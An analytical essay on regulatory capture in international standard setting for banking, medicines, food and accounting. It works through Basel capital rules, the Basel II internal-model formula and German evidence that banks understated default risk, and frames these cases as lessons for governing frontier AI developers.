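# How large firms have shaped international standards in banking, medicines and food, and what would recur with frontier AI developers

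## How four international bodies write rules that countries adopt

An international standard is a rule agreed by an international body that takes legal effect mainly when countries adopt it or trade law refers to it. Such standards determine how much of their lending banks must fund with shareholders' money, what evidence a company must submit for a new medicine, how much pesticide may remain on a lemon and when a firm must report a loss. The bodies that write them have small staffs and cannot legislate, but most countries follow their texts closely. The bodies also rely on the firms that the rules will bind, which know the business and hold much of the data.

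Researchers have debated for decades how much large, established firms shape international standards to their own advantage. The question now applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the rules for them are still being written. Most of the evidence concerns four older bodies: the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) for medicines, the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) for company accounts.

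### Members, observers and votes

The Basel Committee grew out of a bank failure. In June 1974 the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, which had lost heavily on currency trading. Foreign banks had already paid it marks that day when its dollar payments stopped. At the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a circle of large industrial economies, set up the committee. According to the committee's own history, one of its early aims was that no bank should escape supervision by operating across borders. Its members today are 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, and no commercial bank has a seat. The committee's *Organisation and governance* page also lists eight observers, including international organisations and groups of supervisors.

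Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, members decide by consensus, but accounts differ on what that means in practice. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule as unanimity. Officials told the US Government Accountability Office, for its report *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), that members look for broad agreement and do not settle matters by majority or a simple vote. The difference may not matter much, since a few determined members can probably block a proposal under either reading.

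In medicines, the drug regulators of the United States, Europe and Japan founded the standard setter, ICH, in 1990 together with the industry associations of the same three regions, according to *Procedure for Review and Clearance of ICH Guidelines* (2024), a staff manual of the US Food and Drug Administration. They wanted common guidelines so that companies would not have to repeat clinical trials and animal tests for each regulator. A reform in 2015 turned ICH into an association under Swiss law and opened it to more regulators and to other global industry associations. By June 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*, a notice from the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic. Observers may attend the Assembly, which adopts the guidelines, but cannot vote. Members seek consensus, and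 if that fails on a final guideline, only the regulators vote, according to *ICH Reform* by Lindström-Gommers (2016), the Assembly's chair at the time.

Codex is far larger and more open. Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, set it up in the early 1960s to protect consumers' health and keep the food trade fair. Nearly every country is a member, as is the European Union. More than 200 organisations, from industry associations to consumer groups, have observer status, so they can speak and submit papers but not vote. Governments pick their own delegations, some of which include company staff. The commission tries for consensus but can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast. A few bitterly disputed limits on veterinary drug residues have passed by a handful of votes.

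Governments have no seats on the IASB. National accountancy bodies founded its predecessor in 1973, when investors who bought shares abroad faced different accounting rules in every country. The IASB replaced it in 2001. It belongs to a private foundation, whose trustees choose the board's members for their professional competence, mostly from auditing, corporate finance, investment, regulation and universities. A monitoring board of public authorities has overseen the trustees since 2009. The IASB debates in public and decides by vote. Under the constitution in force in the early 2020s, a full board had 14 members and a new standard needed nine votes.

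### How a text without legal force comes to bind

Basel standards bind banks only through domestic law. Under its charter, the Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, and *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* points out that the charter itself is not a treaty. Members still commit to writing the standards into their own rules by an agreed date. Those rules may be stricter than the standards, and since 2012 the committee has published reviews of whether they are laxer. Banking agencies write the rules in the United States, while the legislature does so in the European Union. This domestic step can cause delays. US regulators proposed rules for many of the 2017 and 2019 standards only in September 2023, and GAO found them still unfinished in March 2025. Countries outside the committee also adopt its standards, partly because foreign supervisors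 and lenders judge their banks by them.

ICH guidelines reach companies in fewer steps. Once the ICH Assembly approves one, the FDA reformats it and issues it as its own guidance. FDA staff may make only minor editorial corrections, because anything larger would need fresh approval from every ICH party, whereas an ordinary FDA guidance can change considerably while the agency's offices review it. In Europe, the main scientific committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) turns the finished guideline into a European one. EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Registration of Pharmaceuticals* cites a 2024 survey, commissioned by ICH, which found that European authorities apply the guidelines without unjustified changes. To join ICH, a regulator must already have implemented three of the guidelines, including the one on good clinical practice.

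The ICH E6 guideline, which covers how companies run trials on people, is only loosely binding. Its latest revision took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025. The FDA (2025) published the same text that September, but only as guidance, and Bieze (2025) stresses in *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* that this creates no enforceable duty. On its draft versions of ICH guidelines, the FDA tells companies that they may use another approach if it satisfies the law. Few have much reason to, because a company that follows the guideline uses a method the regulator has already accepted, while one that departs from it has to argue its case, perhaps to regulators in several countries.

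Codex standards gained legal weight in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened and its Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS agreement) took effect. Before then, a country could ignore the standards without legal consequences. The agreement requires WTO members to base their food-safety rules on international standards where these exist, and it names Codex as the source. A national rule that conforms to Codex is presumed lawful. A country may set stricter rules to protect its consumers, but it must justify them scientifically, and exporting countries can challenge them.

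The European Union had already banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones when Codex adopted standards in 1995, by 33 votes to 29, that treated several of these hormones as safe when farmers used them properly. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the European ban did not rest on an adequate risk assessment. The Union kept the ban, and in 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States and Canada to retaliate against European exports worth about 117 million US dollars and 11 million Canadian dollars a year, respectively. This pressure falls mostly on countries whose food rules are stricter than the Codex standard, since exporters have no reason to challenge laxer rules.

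The European Union endorses international accounting standards one at a time before they become law. A 2002 regulation required companies with shares or bonds on European exchanges to prepare their group accounts under the IASB's standards, in most cases from 2005. For each new standard, a private advisory group gives an opinion, a committee of member states votes, the European Parliament and the Council may object, and the European Commission then adopts the standard into EU law. The EU can therefore reject a standard or leave out part of it, which lets European politicians put pressure on the IASB. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the IASB's standards for most of their listed companies, but the United States keeps its own standards for domestic companies.

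### Bank capital in one example

Basel rules are about capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders, or from similar sources that absorb losses, and that the bank does not have to pay back. The term does not mean cash in a vault. When borrowers default, the losses come out of capital first, and depositors lose nothing until it has run out.

The committee issued its first capital standard, Basel I, in July 1988. The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s had made supervisors fear that the capital of the big international banks was shrinking while their risks grew. *Basel 2 at a Time of Financial Peril* (Cornford, 2008) explains that there was also a commercial motive, because American and European banks wanted to compete on equal terms with Japanese banks, which worked under different capital rules. The accord required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their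 risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

A risk weight is the percentage by which a bank multiplies an asset before it applies the requirement. Suppose a bank lends 100 to an ordinary company. Basel I gave such a loan a weight of 100%, so it counted in full:

100 × 100% × 8% = 8

The bank had to fund at least 8 of the loan with capital and could borrow the other 92, for instance from depositors. If it lent the same 100 to a bank in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the weight was 20% and the capital needed fell to 1.6. For a loan to an OECD government, the weight was zero and the bank needed no capital.

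The capital a bank must hold depends on its risk weights as well as the headline 8% requirement. Halving a bank's risk weights reduces the capital it needs as much as cutting the requirement to 4% would, and far fewer people will notice. Under the standardised approach, the weights come from a table in the rules. Under the internal-models approach, which the committee extended to credit risk in its second accord of 2004, they are calculated from the bank's own estimates of how risky its loans are.

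### One rule's path through the Basel Committee

The credit-risk rules of December 2017 show how the Basel Committee develops a standard. In 2013 the committee reported that internal models had made large banks' capital figures complex and hard to compare. The committee's senior members then wrote a work plan that directed their staff to restrict the models. The Policy Development Group, one level down, set up working groups of specialists from the member central banks and supervisors, and these specialists wrote the first proposals. Any member institution can join such a group, according to the committee's *Policy development and implementation review*.

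The committee estimates the cost of a proposed rule largely from figures that banks volunteer in a quantitative impact study. Supervisors send banks a template, and the banks that take part fill in their capital and exposures. In the United States, the Federal Reserve collects the answers and passes them on without the banks' names. Analysts from the member institutions then apply the proposed risk weights to the data and compare the capital each bank would need with the capital it has.

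The Committee must consult the public on a standard, normally for 90 days. For the package of reforms that ended in 2019, GAO counted 13 consultation papers and about 750 letters. American organisations sent 47 letters on the standardised approach to credit risk but only eight on the output floor, a limit on how far models can lower a bank's total. Committee groups also met large industry associations in person. The working groups summarised the letters and suggested changes, and a draft could go through several rounds. The first consultation paper on the standardised approach, in December 2014, dropped credit-rating agencies' ratings. After respondents objected that the replacement was complicated and measured risk poorly, the second paper, a year later, restored the ratings.

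Drafts then went from the working groups to the Policy Development Group, the committee and finally its oversight body, the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, which endorsed the result. Where members could not agree, they sometimes let each country choose between agreed alternatives. For example, the final text offers a method without credit ratings because American law forbids their use in capital rules. In other cases they kept the existing rule, as they did when they could not agree on new risk weights for government debt.

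The final rules kept the output floor, at 72.5%. If a bank's models put its risk-weighted assets at 50 and the regulator's table gives 100, the bank must now count 72.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, the capital it must hold rises from 4 to 5.8. There is no public record of how the members negotiated the 72.5% figure, because the committee's discussions are confidential and the US agencies had their negotiating positions removed from the published version of GAO's audit.

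### What one text is worth to a firm

Capital costs a bank more than borrowed money because shareholders want a higher return than depositors. If shareholders expect 12% a year and depositors 4%, holding 8 of capital against a loan of 100 costs the bank 0.64 a year more than funding that 8 with deposits. Lowering the loan's risk weight from 100% to 50% halves this extra cost, which saves the bank 0.32 a year per 100 lent, or 1.6 billion a year on 500 billion of such loans.

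Actual savings are likely to be smaller. Some economists point out that shareholders in a safer bank bear less risk and should accept a lower return. And, as Cornford stresses, the rule changes the price of a loan only if it requires more capital than the bank would have held anyway. But even a fraction of the estimated savings would pay for many comment letters and trips to Basel.

International standards matter more to firms because so many countries adopt them. By the second half of the 1990s, more than 100 countries had written Basel I into their rules, although the committee had designed it for internationally active banks from a dozen countries. The other three bodies also let firms rely on one standard in many countries. A drug company can run one set of trials for America, Europe and Japan, and a pesticide maker whose product has a Codex limit can expect most countries to accept crops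 treated with it. A firm that wants to change its costs in a hundred countries can try to influence one draft, usually handled by a few dozen specialists, instead of persuading a hundred governments separately.

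## What capture means and what would prove it

Firms have a strong motive to shape international standards, but that does not show that they succeeded, or that the public lost anything if they did. Researchers call it regulatory capture when firms shape rules in ways that harm the public. They have argued about it for more than fifty years, largely over how much evidence it takes to prove it.

### Stigler's theory of acquired regulation

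The modern debate begins with Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which then works mostly for the industry's benefit. Many economists at the time assumed instead that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Later writers called Stigler's idea "regulatory capture", a phrase that does not appear in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

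According to Stigler, an industry can want four things from a government: money, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. Money is less attractive because new firms will enter the industry to share it. For example, American quotas on oil imports cost consumers about 5 billion dollars a year. The refiners would have gained as much from 2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to split it with every new refinery.

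Voters put up with this because each loses too little from any one policy to study it, while the industry gains enough to pay for a campaign. The four standard setters don't answer to voters, but the same reasoning applies. A large bank may have hundreds of millions at stake in a consultation paper on risk weights, while a depositor has almost nothing to gain from reading it.

Stigler thought that the largest firms do not always gain the most from regulation. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence in politics than their market share would suggest. A rule that favours an industry may therefore do little for its largest firms.

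The weak point in Stigler's theory is how he inferred a rule's purpose. In a later essay, he argued that researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation makes somebody richer, so researchers will find winners whether or not the rule was meant to benefit them.

### The test of Carpenter and Moss

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher bar. They define capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, by the intent and action of the industry itself. A researcher who alleges it should:

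- describe the public interest in the matter clearly enough that someone could show the description to be wrong;
- show that the rule moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry sought this move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Few accusations of capture meet the full test. Older studies often cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records one interested person's prediction and is not evidence that the commission did so. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, an American agency created in 1938, comes closest to meeting the test. It had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start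 by the time Stigler wrote. Even in this case, they say, proof that the airlines caused the policy remains elusive.

Carpenter and Moss admit that requiring evidence of intent will miss some real cases of capture, but they accept this because they think false accusations are more common. That trade-off is harder to defend for a body like the Basel Committee, which negotiates in confidence, because unreleased records make it harder to prove what part banks played in its decisions.

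They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak if the rule still does more good than having no rule, and strong if the public would be better off without it or with a complete replacement. Suppose lobbying by banks cuts the capital required against a loan of 100 from 8 to 6. If the lower requirement still prevents enough bank failures to justify its cost, the capture is weak.

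### Access, lobbying success and influence

Suppose a banking association asks the Basel Committee to lower the risk weight on one type of loan from 100% to 70%, and the final rule sets it at 80%. The association had access if it put its case to the people writing the rule. It had lobbying success because the final weight moved towards its request, whatever caused the move. It had influence only if the weight would have been higher without its efforts. Calling the result capture would also require showing that 80% serves the public worse than the weight the committee would otherwise have chosen.

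The committee may have concluded independently that 80% was right. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his chapter of the same book, Carpenter warns that a decision can match an industry's wishes because the two interests coincide, or because the regulator gave reasonable weight to facts about the firms.

Access is the easiest of these to document. *Bank Lobbying* (Igan and Lambert, 2019) describes a study of White House visitor logs from 2009 to 2015 that identified 2,286 meetings between federal officials and executives of large companies. Companies that spent more on lobbying and gave more to Barack Obama's campaigns were more likely to get meetings, and the share prices of companies with access did better. The meetings were evidently valuable to the companies, but the logs do not record whether any rule changed.

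Capture differs from corruption, which is the abuse of public office for private gain, often through bribery. Capture requires no bribes and is usually legal. An honest official can produce a captured rule by relying on the only people who understand the subject.

### How honest officials end up with one-sided rules

Berman's *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* (2017) describes two ways international bodies can be captured. Information capture happens when a regulator depends on the industry for the knowledge it needs to write rules. The Basel Committee is exposed to this whenever it estimates the cost of a proposal from figures that banks volunteer. Representational capture happens when a regulator hears mostly from one side. Berman's example is Codex, where industry associations vastly outnumber consumer groups among the observers.

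Dependence on industry data and unbalanced participation need different remedies. If a regulator has only the companies' data, it needs its own measurements, even if it hears from everyone. Excellent laboratories won't help a regulator hear from people other than exporters; it needs to bring them in, probably at its own expense. Neither problem proves that a particular rule was bad.

Lall's *From failure to failure* (2012) summarises the political scientists Mattli and Woods's account of capture in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009). They argue that capture is more likely where a body works in secret and admits few outsiders than where it has open forums, fair procedures and oversight. To prevent capture even in an open body, the people who lose from a rule must know how it harms them, have allies with expertise, money and an organisation, and share with those allies an idea of how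 to regulate instead. Lall adds that the timing of each group's arrival also matters.

The Basel Committee's public consultations meet only part of this list. Anyone may send a letter, but a useful one about risk weights takes an expert several weeks to write, and banks can pay for that work far more easily than depositors can.

This approach lets a researcher judge the procedure without first deciding which rule would be best for the public. Porter (2011), in *Third time lucky or out after three strikes?*, counts that as an advantage. It also limits what the approach can establish, since a closed committee might still write a good rule. Porter and Lall both drew on Mattli and Woods to assess Basel III, the capital standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Porter concluded that the standards served the public on balance, while Lall concluded that large banks had skewed them in their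 own favor. To judge whether standards were captured, researchers eventually have to say what a good rule would have looked like.

### Weaker rules and stricter rules

Most recent complaints about capture concern rules that firms weakened. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they include cases where the rules stay strict on paper but nobody enforces them. Stigler worried more about the opposite case, where an industry wants regulation because it keeps competitors out.

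A large firm can benefit from a strict rule that it has to obey if its competitors find the rule harder to meet. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a new safety test costs every company 10 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with sales of 1 billion and 20% for one with sales of 50 million. The small company may have to raise its prices or close, and the large one can take over its customers.

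Such effects also come from rules that nobody designed to produce them. The economist Sam Peltzman cites American drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Both impose high fixed costs that large firms bear more easily, and many small banks disappeared after Dodd-Frank. Yet both may have made the public safer overall. Berman similarly complains that ICH's guidelines for new medicines raise costs for generic drug makers.

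The effects of a rule are weak evidence of capture on their own, as a dispute over cotton dust shows. American regulators limited the dust, which damages textile workers' lungs when they breathe it. The economist Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they complied with them, presumably because the cost of the equipment now deterred newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might have survived because the public supported them, or because American rules are hard to change.

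They also expect firms to unite more easily behind a weaker rule, which saves all of them money, than behind a stricter one, which hurts some of them. If so, an industry-wide association will mostly ask for weaker rules, and there is a greater risk of firms using stricter rules to raise their rivals' costs when the largest firms lobby on their own.

### Three hard examples

Firms can influence a standard without capturing it if they are right and their evidence improves the rule. For example, a committee might propose a risk weight of 60% for a type of loan, then change it to 50% after banks produce twenty years of loss data showing that the lower figure is accurate.

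Now suppose the committee has drafted weights for ten loan portfolios of equal size, all of which should be weighted at 50%. It has set five at 60% and five at 40%, so the average is correct. The banks send data only on the five that are too high. The committee corrects those five, the average falls to 45%, and the banks need 10% less capital than they should. If the banks held back the other data on purpose, this could well meet Carpenter and Moss's definition, even though a researcher who checked the amendments one by one would find each one justified.

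**The industry asks for a stricter rule.** A large food company may want tougher hygiene standards because one careless competitor can frighten customers away from everyone's products, or because small competitors cannot afford to meet the standards. It may well have both motives but will mention only safety in its letters, so the details of its request are better evidence. If the company insists on an expensive test it already uses when a cheaper one would protect consumers equally well, safety does not explain the choice. If no cheaper test would do, the rule may be worth having even though the company profits from it.

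If banks lobby one committee intensively and an otherwise identical committee not at all, and both adopt the same rule, then the lobbying changed nothing. The banks had access and lobbying success but no influence, so there was no capture, even if the rule is bad.

In practice the committees are unlikely to be so alike. Consumer groups may have pressed the first one for a stricter text, in which case the banks influenced the outcome by keeping the rule where it was. Members of the second may have given the banks what they wanted without being asked, because banks had threatened them over an earlier rule. Or they may have worked with bankers for so long that they think like them. Carpenter and Moss, following James Kwak, call this cultural capture. They require the same proof of it as of other kinds of capture, namely that firms set out to shape the officials' thinking for their own benefit,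 at the public's expense.

### What each research method can show

To say that a firm influenced a standard is to say that the standard would have been different without the firm's efforts. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers estimate it using several methods, each of which can give the wrong answer.

One method is process tracing, which Lall used for Basel. The researcher reconstructs the sequence of drafts, meetings and decisions from documents and interviews. At best, this can show that a clause first appeared in a bank's letter, that officials had opposed it, and that they gave in after a particular meeting. But the crucial records are often secret, and the people interviewed have reasons to slant their accounts. Lobbyists like to impress their clients, and officials like to appear independent. Researchers also tend to pick scandals, which are weak evidence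 of how often firms shape ordinary rules in the same way.

Comparing drafts with comment letters covers many more decisions. The researcher lists what each letter asked for and checks whether the final text moved in that direction. This measures lobbying success, which shows influence only if the researcher can rule out other explanations. Groups may ask for more than they expect to get, so a group that is satisfied with the result can appear to have lost. A firm that helped shape the first draft has no need to write a letter, so the count misses its biggest success. A tally of requests may also give a corrected footnote the same weight as a clause worth billions.

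Researchers can also compare places that decided the same issue under different pressures. Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back a new competitor. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Stigler conceded that better roads could be a result of looser limits as well as a cause, since states that gained more from trucks had more reason to build good highways. Countries are harder to compare than American states because they differ in even more respects. An international committee also produces a single text, so this method works better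 for studying what governments argued beforehand, or how they adopted the text afterwards, than for studying the text itself.

The best statistics are on lobbying in the United States, where a 1995 law requires lobbyists to disclose their fees and the issues they work on. Igan and Lambert review this evidence, relying mainly on four studies that one or both of them helped to write. One study covered 47 financial bills between 1999 and 2006. Of the bills that would have loosened the rules, 16% became law, while none of those that would have tightened them did. The researchers then followed individual legislators through successive versions of similar bills, so that fixed beliefs could not explain a change of position. Legislators were 3.7 percentage points more likely to switch towards deregulation when lobbying spending was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between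 bills).

Even this does not prove capture, because the lobbyists may have had good arguments or the later bills may have contained sensible compromises. Lambert tried to separate capture from honest persuasion in a study of bank supervision. Banks that lobbied were about 45% less likely to face severe enforcement action. If these banks had merely shown supervisors that they were sound, they should have done well afterwards. Instead they took more risks and performed worse than other banks, which is much stronger evidence of capture than the enforcement figures alone. Igan and Lambert conclude that the findings fit capture, but concede that the motives behind lobbying are extremely hard to establish. Berman notes that international bodies are largely free of the laws that countries use to manage capture, so researchers who study them usually lack such data.

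### Questions for banking, medicines and food

Since no single method is enough, the evidence on each standard setter has to answer several questions:

- What rule would have served the public, and could a critic show that answer to be wrong?
- Did the final rule depart from it, and was the result too weak or needlessly strict?
- What did the firms ask for, and what did they do to get it?
- Would the rule have been different without them?
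- Could the regulator check what the firms told it, and did anyone with money and expertise argue the other side?
- Did the whole industry gain, or only its largest firms?
- Was the public still better off with the rule than without it?

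## Letting banks measure their own risk: the internal models of Basel II

Basel II, the Basel Committee's capital accord of June 2004, made banks' own information part of the rule by letting them use internal models to measure their risk. A bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default and puts the estimates into a formula that sets its capital requirement. Lower estimates reduce the requirement, so the bank has a reason to be optimistic, and its supervisor knows less about the borrowers than the bank does.

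The same problem can arise wherever a regulated firm supplies the measurement its own obligations depend on. Colliard (2015) observes that risk models have become a strategic choice for financial firms, because regulators and investors see the results. These models can also be very wrong. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row that, according to its models, should each have happened once in 10^135 years. A model can be that wrong without any dishonesty, which makes deliberate bias hard to prove.

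### Why supervisors wanted models

Basel I gave nearly all company loans the same risk weight, so a bank needed as much capital to lend to a company that was almost certain to repay as to one close to bankruptcy. The weaker company paid more interest, so lending to it earned the bank more on the same capital. Banks could sell their safest loans, for which the capital requirement was too high, and keep the risky ones, for which it was too low. This would increase their risk without showing up in their capital ratios.

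This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging a business to reduce the burden of a rule without reducing the risk the rule is meant to control. According to *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013), an important reason for Basel II was to leave less room for such arbitrage. Regulators also hoped banks would become better at modelling risk as they prepared for the new rules. GAO agreed that the accord could improve risk management, but considered its effect on banks' capital uncertain.

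The regulators' case is easy to test, as Carpenter and Moss would want. If models make capital follow risk more closely, loans with lower risk weights should default less often and lose the bank less money.

### From an estimate to a capital requirement

The approach has two versions for loans to companies. In the foundation version, the bank estimates only the probability of default (PD), and the Basel Committee supplies the other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates the loss given default (LGD), which is the share of the loan it will fail to recover if the borrower defaults. For a loan that is not in default, the calculation is:

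w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w)

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln(PD))²

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

Risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD

The symbols have these meanings:

- PD is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD the share of the exposure then lost, both written as decimals.
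- EAD, the exposure at default, is the amount the borrower will owe at that point.
- M is the effective maturity of the loan in years.
- R is the correlation, a measure of how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the general economy. It lies between 24% for the safest companies and 12% for the riskiest, and w sets where in that range a company falls.
- b determines how steeply capital rises with maturity.
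- N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean zero and variance one, is no greater than x. G is the inverse of N, so it turns a probability back into a value of x.
- ln is the natural logarithm and e is its base, about 2.718.
- K is the capital required per unit of exposure. Multiplying it by 12.5, which is 1 divided by 8%, turns it into a risk weight.

The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning behind the formula, which builds on a model by the economist Robert Merton in which a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. The bank's estimated probability of default (PD) is for an ordinary year. The formula converts it into the default rate for a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse, and the bank must hold enough capital to survive that year.

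For a loan of 100 million with a PD of 1%, an LGD of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years, the correlation R is 19.3% and the default rate in the terrible year is 14.0%. With 45% lost on each default, the bank loses 6.3% of its lending. The formula subtracts the average yearly loss of 0.45%, which the bank should cover from interest income and provisions, leaving 5.9%. The maturity term multiplies this by 1.26, because a longer loan gives the borrower more time to deteriorate. The result is a K of 7.4%, a risk weight of 92.3% and a capital requirement of 7.4 million.

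If the bank estimates the PD at 0.5% instead, the default rate in the terrible year drops to 9.8% and the risk weight to 69.6%. The bank now needs 5.6 million of capital. Halving one estimate has cut its requirement by 1.8 million, or about a quarter.

The Basel Committee published risk weights for a range of estimates at the same LGD and maturity. The last column applies the 8% requirement to them:

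| Bank's estimate of PD | Risk weight | Capital on a loan of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 14.4% | 1.2 million |
| 0.5% | 69.6% | 5.6 million |
| 1% | 92.3% | 7.4 million |
| 3% | 128.4% | 10.3 million |
| 10% | 193.1% | 15.4 million |

Under the standardised approach, a loan to a company without a credit rating needs 8 million of capital whatever its PD. Under the internal models, risk weights rise steeply at low PDs and more slowly at higher ones, so a bank gains most from lowering the estimates for its safest borrowers. Cutting a PD from 1% to 0.5% lowers the risk weight by 23 percentage points, while cutting it from 3% to 2.5% lowers it by only 6.

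Capital is proportional to LGD. A bank on the advanced version that estimates LGD at 30% instead of 45% reduces its requirement by a third. If it also lowers its PD estimate from 1% to 0.5%, it needs 3.7 million in capital instead of 7.4 million for the same loan. These figures leave out the 1.06 multiplier that the accord applied to the results for credit risk.

The committee also relied on large banks for part of the formula. It derived the correlations for company loans from supervisors' data. For household loans, it worked backwards from supervisors' loss records and large international banks' own estimates of the capital they needed, to find correlations that would produce similar figures.

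### The checks on banks' estimates

In its explanatory note, the committee acknowledged that banks have an incentive to minimise the capital they hold, and it gave possible errors in banks' estimates as one reason for preparing for a one-in-a-thousand year. The accord contained several safeguards. A bank needed its supervisor's approval and, after the transition, at least five years of data for estimating its PDs. It could not report a PD below 0.03% for a company. It had to move a whole class of loans within a business unit to its internal models at once, so that it could not move only the loans whose capital requirements would fall. It could return to the standardised approach only in extraordinary circumstances.

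LGD was harder to control. Banks recover less from defaulted loans in a recession, when collateral loses value, so LGD estimates should assume a downturn. The committee considered a standard formula for converting average LGDs into downturn LGDs, but decided that banks' methods were still changing too fast and left the adjustment to the banks.

Checking a PD against actual defaults is also difficult. If 200 borrowers each have a 1% chance of defaulting in a given year, independently of one another, two will default on average. A bank that reports a PD of 0.5% predicts only one default, but even if its figure were correct, two or more borrowers would default in about one year out of four. A supervisor who sees two defaults therefore learns very little. Real defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so it takes even longer to show that an estimate is too low.

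### What the impact studies predicted

The fourth quantitative impact study, QIS-4, tested the new rules on 26 American institutions before they took effect. According to the Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006), their combined minimum capital would have fallen by 15.5%, and for half of them the drop would have been at least 26%. On a slightly broader measure, the requirement would have fallen by 61% for home mortgages and 74% for home-equity credit lines, and risen by 66% for credit cards.

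The regulators then asked some of the banks about large loans that several of them had made jointly. The banks assigned very different amounts of capital to the same loans, and some consistently assigned less than others. They disagreed in similar ways about mortgages with the same credit scores and other characteristics. These disagreements are more troubling than the overall fall, because the banks could not all have been right about the same borrower.

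The results also had innocent explanations. Banks had done the work quickly, with incomplete data, in a good year for the economy. Only a handful had adjusted any LGDs for a downturn, which made the capital figures too low. But few had counted all their collateral and guarantees, which made the capital figures too high. The regulators could not tell which error was larger. Still, according to the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, all the agencies considered the results unacceptable. They delayed the timetable and kept the existing leverage ratio, a minimum capital requirement that does not depend on risk weights. American banks were still using the Basel I rules when mortgage losses set off the financial crisis in 2007, so these low mortgage figures did not cause it.

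The Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) reports a wider study, covering 31 countries. Minimum capital at large international banks in the G10 countries would fall by 7.1% under the advanced version and 1.3% under the foundation version. It would rise by 1.7% under the standardised approach, which none of these banks planned to use. For smaller G10 banks, it would fall by 26.7% under the advanced version, although only 12 of them supplied figures for it, and by 1.3% under the standardised approach.

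These averages come from different sets of banks, so the gaps between them do not show how much less capital a given bank would need if it switched. To estimate that, the committee looked at banks that had calculated their capital in more than one way. Large G10 banks needed 13.3% less under the foundation version than under the standardised approach, and those that could compare the foundation and advanced versions needed another 5.1% less under the advanced one. The committee regarded these reductions as an incentive for banks to adopt the models. Some fall in capital was therefore intended, and a fall alone does not show that banks abused the rules.

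### How German banks rated the same borrowers

The most detailed evidence comes from Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015), a draft of a later article, used the central bank's register of loans of at least 1.5 million euros. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample applied to use internal models, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Many banks ended up with more than 100 models, containing thousands of parameters.

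The 45 banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, over several years, as supervisors approved each model. They also reported PDs for loans they had not yet moved. A low PD lowered the bank's capital requirement only if the loan was in an approved portfolio, so Behn and colleagues could compare PDs that affected capital requirements with those that did not.

Between 2008 and 2012, banks estimated an average probability of default of 1.8% in the approved portfolios and 2.6% in the others. But the approved portfolios had higher actual default rates, at 2.1% to 3.0% of loans a year compared with 1.9% to 2.6% in the others. They still had lower average risk weights, at 49% compared with 62%.

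### Could the lower weights reflect safer lending?

Lower risk weights would be what the committee intended if banks had simply moved their safest loans first. The default rates count against this explanation, but the portfolios may have differed in other ways. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of the 45 banks in the same year, where one bank had moved its loan to the new approach and the other had not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default, which does not depend on the collateral either bank held. Across the study's comparisons, PDs in approved portfolios were 22% to 45% lower.

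Interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they reported. They charged the same company more on loans in approved portfolios, even though they reported a lower PD for it. Behn and colleagues had to work out these rates from repayment records and could do so for only a small part of the sample. A bank might also charge more because the borrower couldn't get a loan elsewhere.

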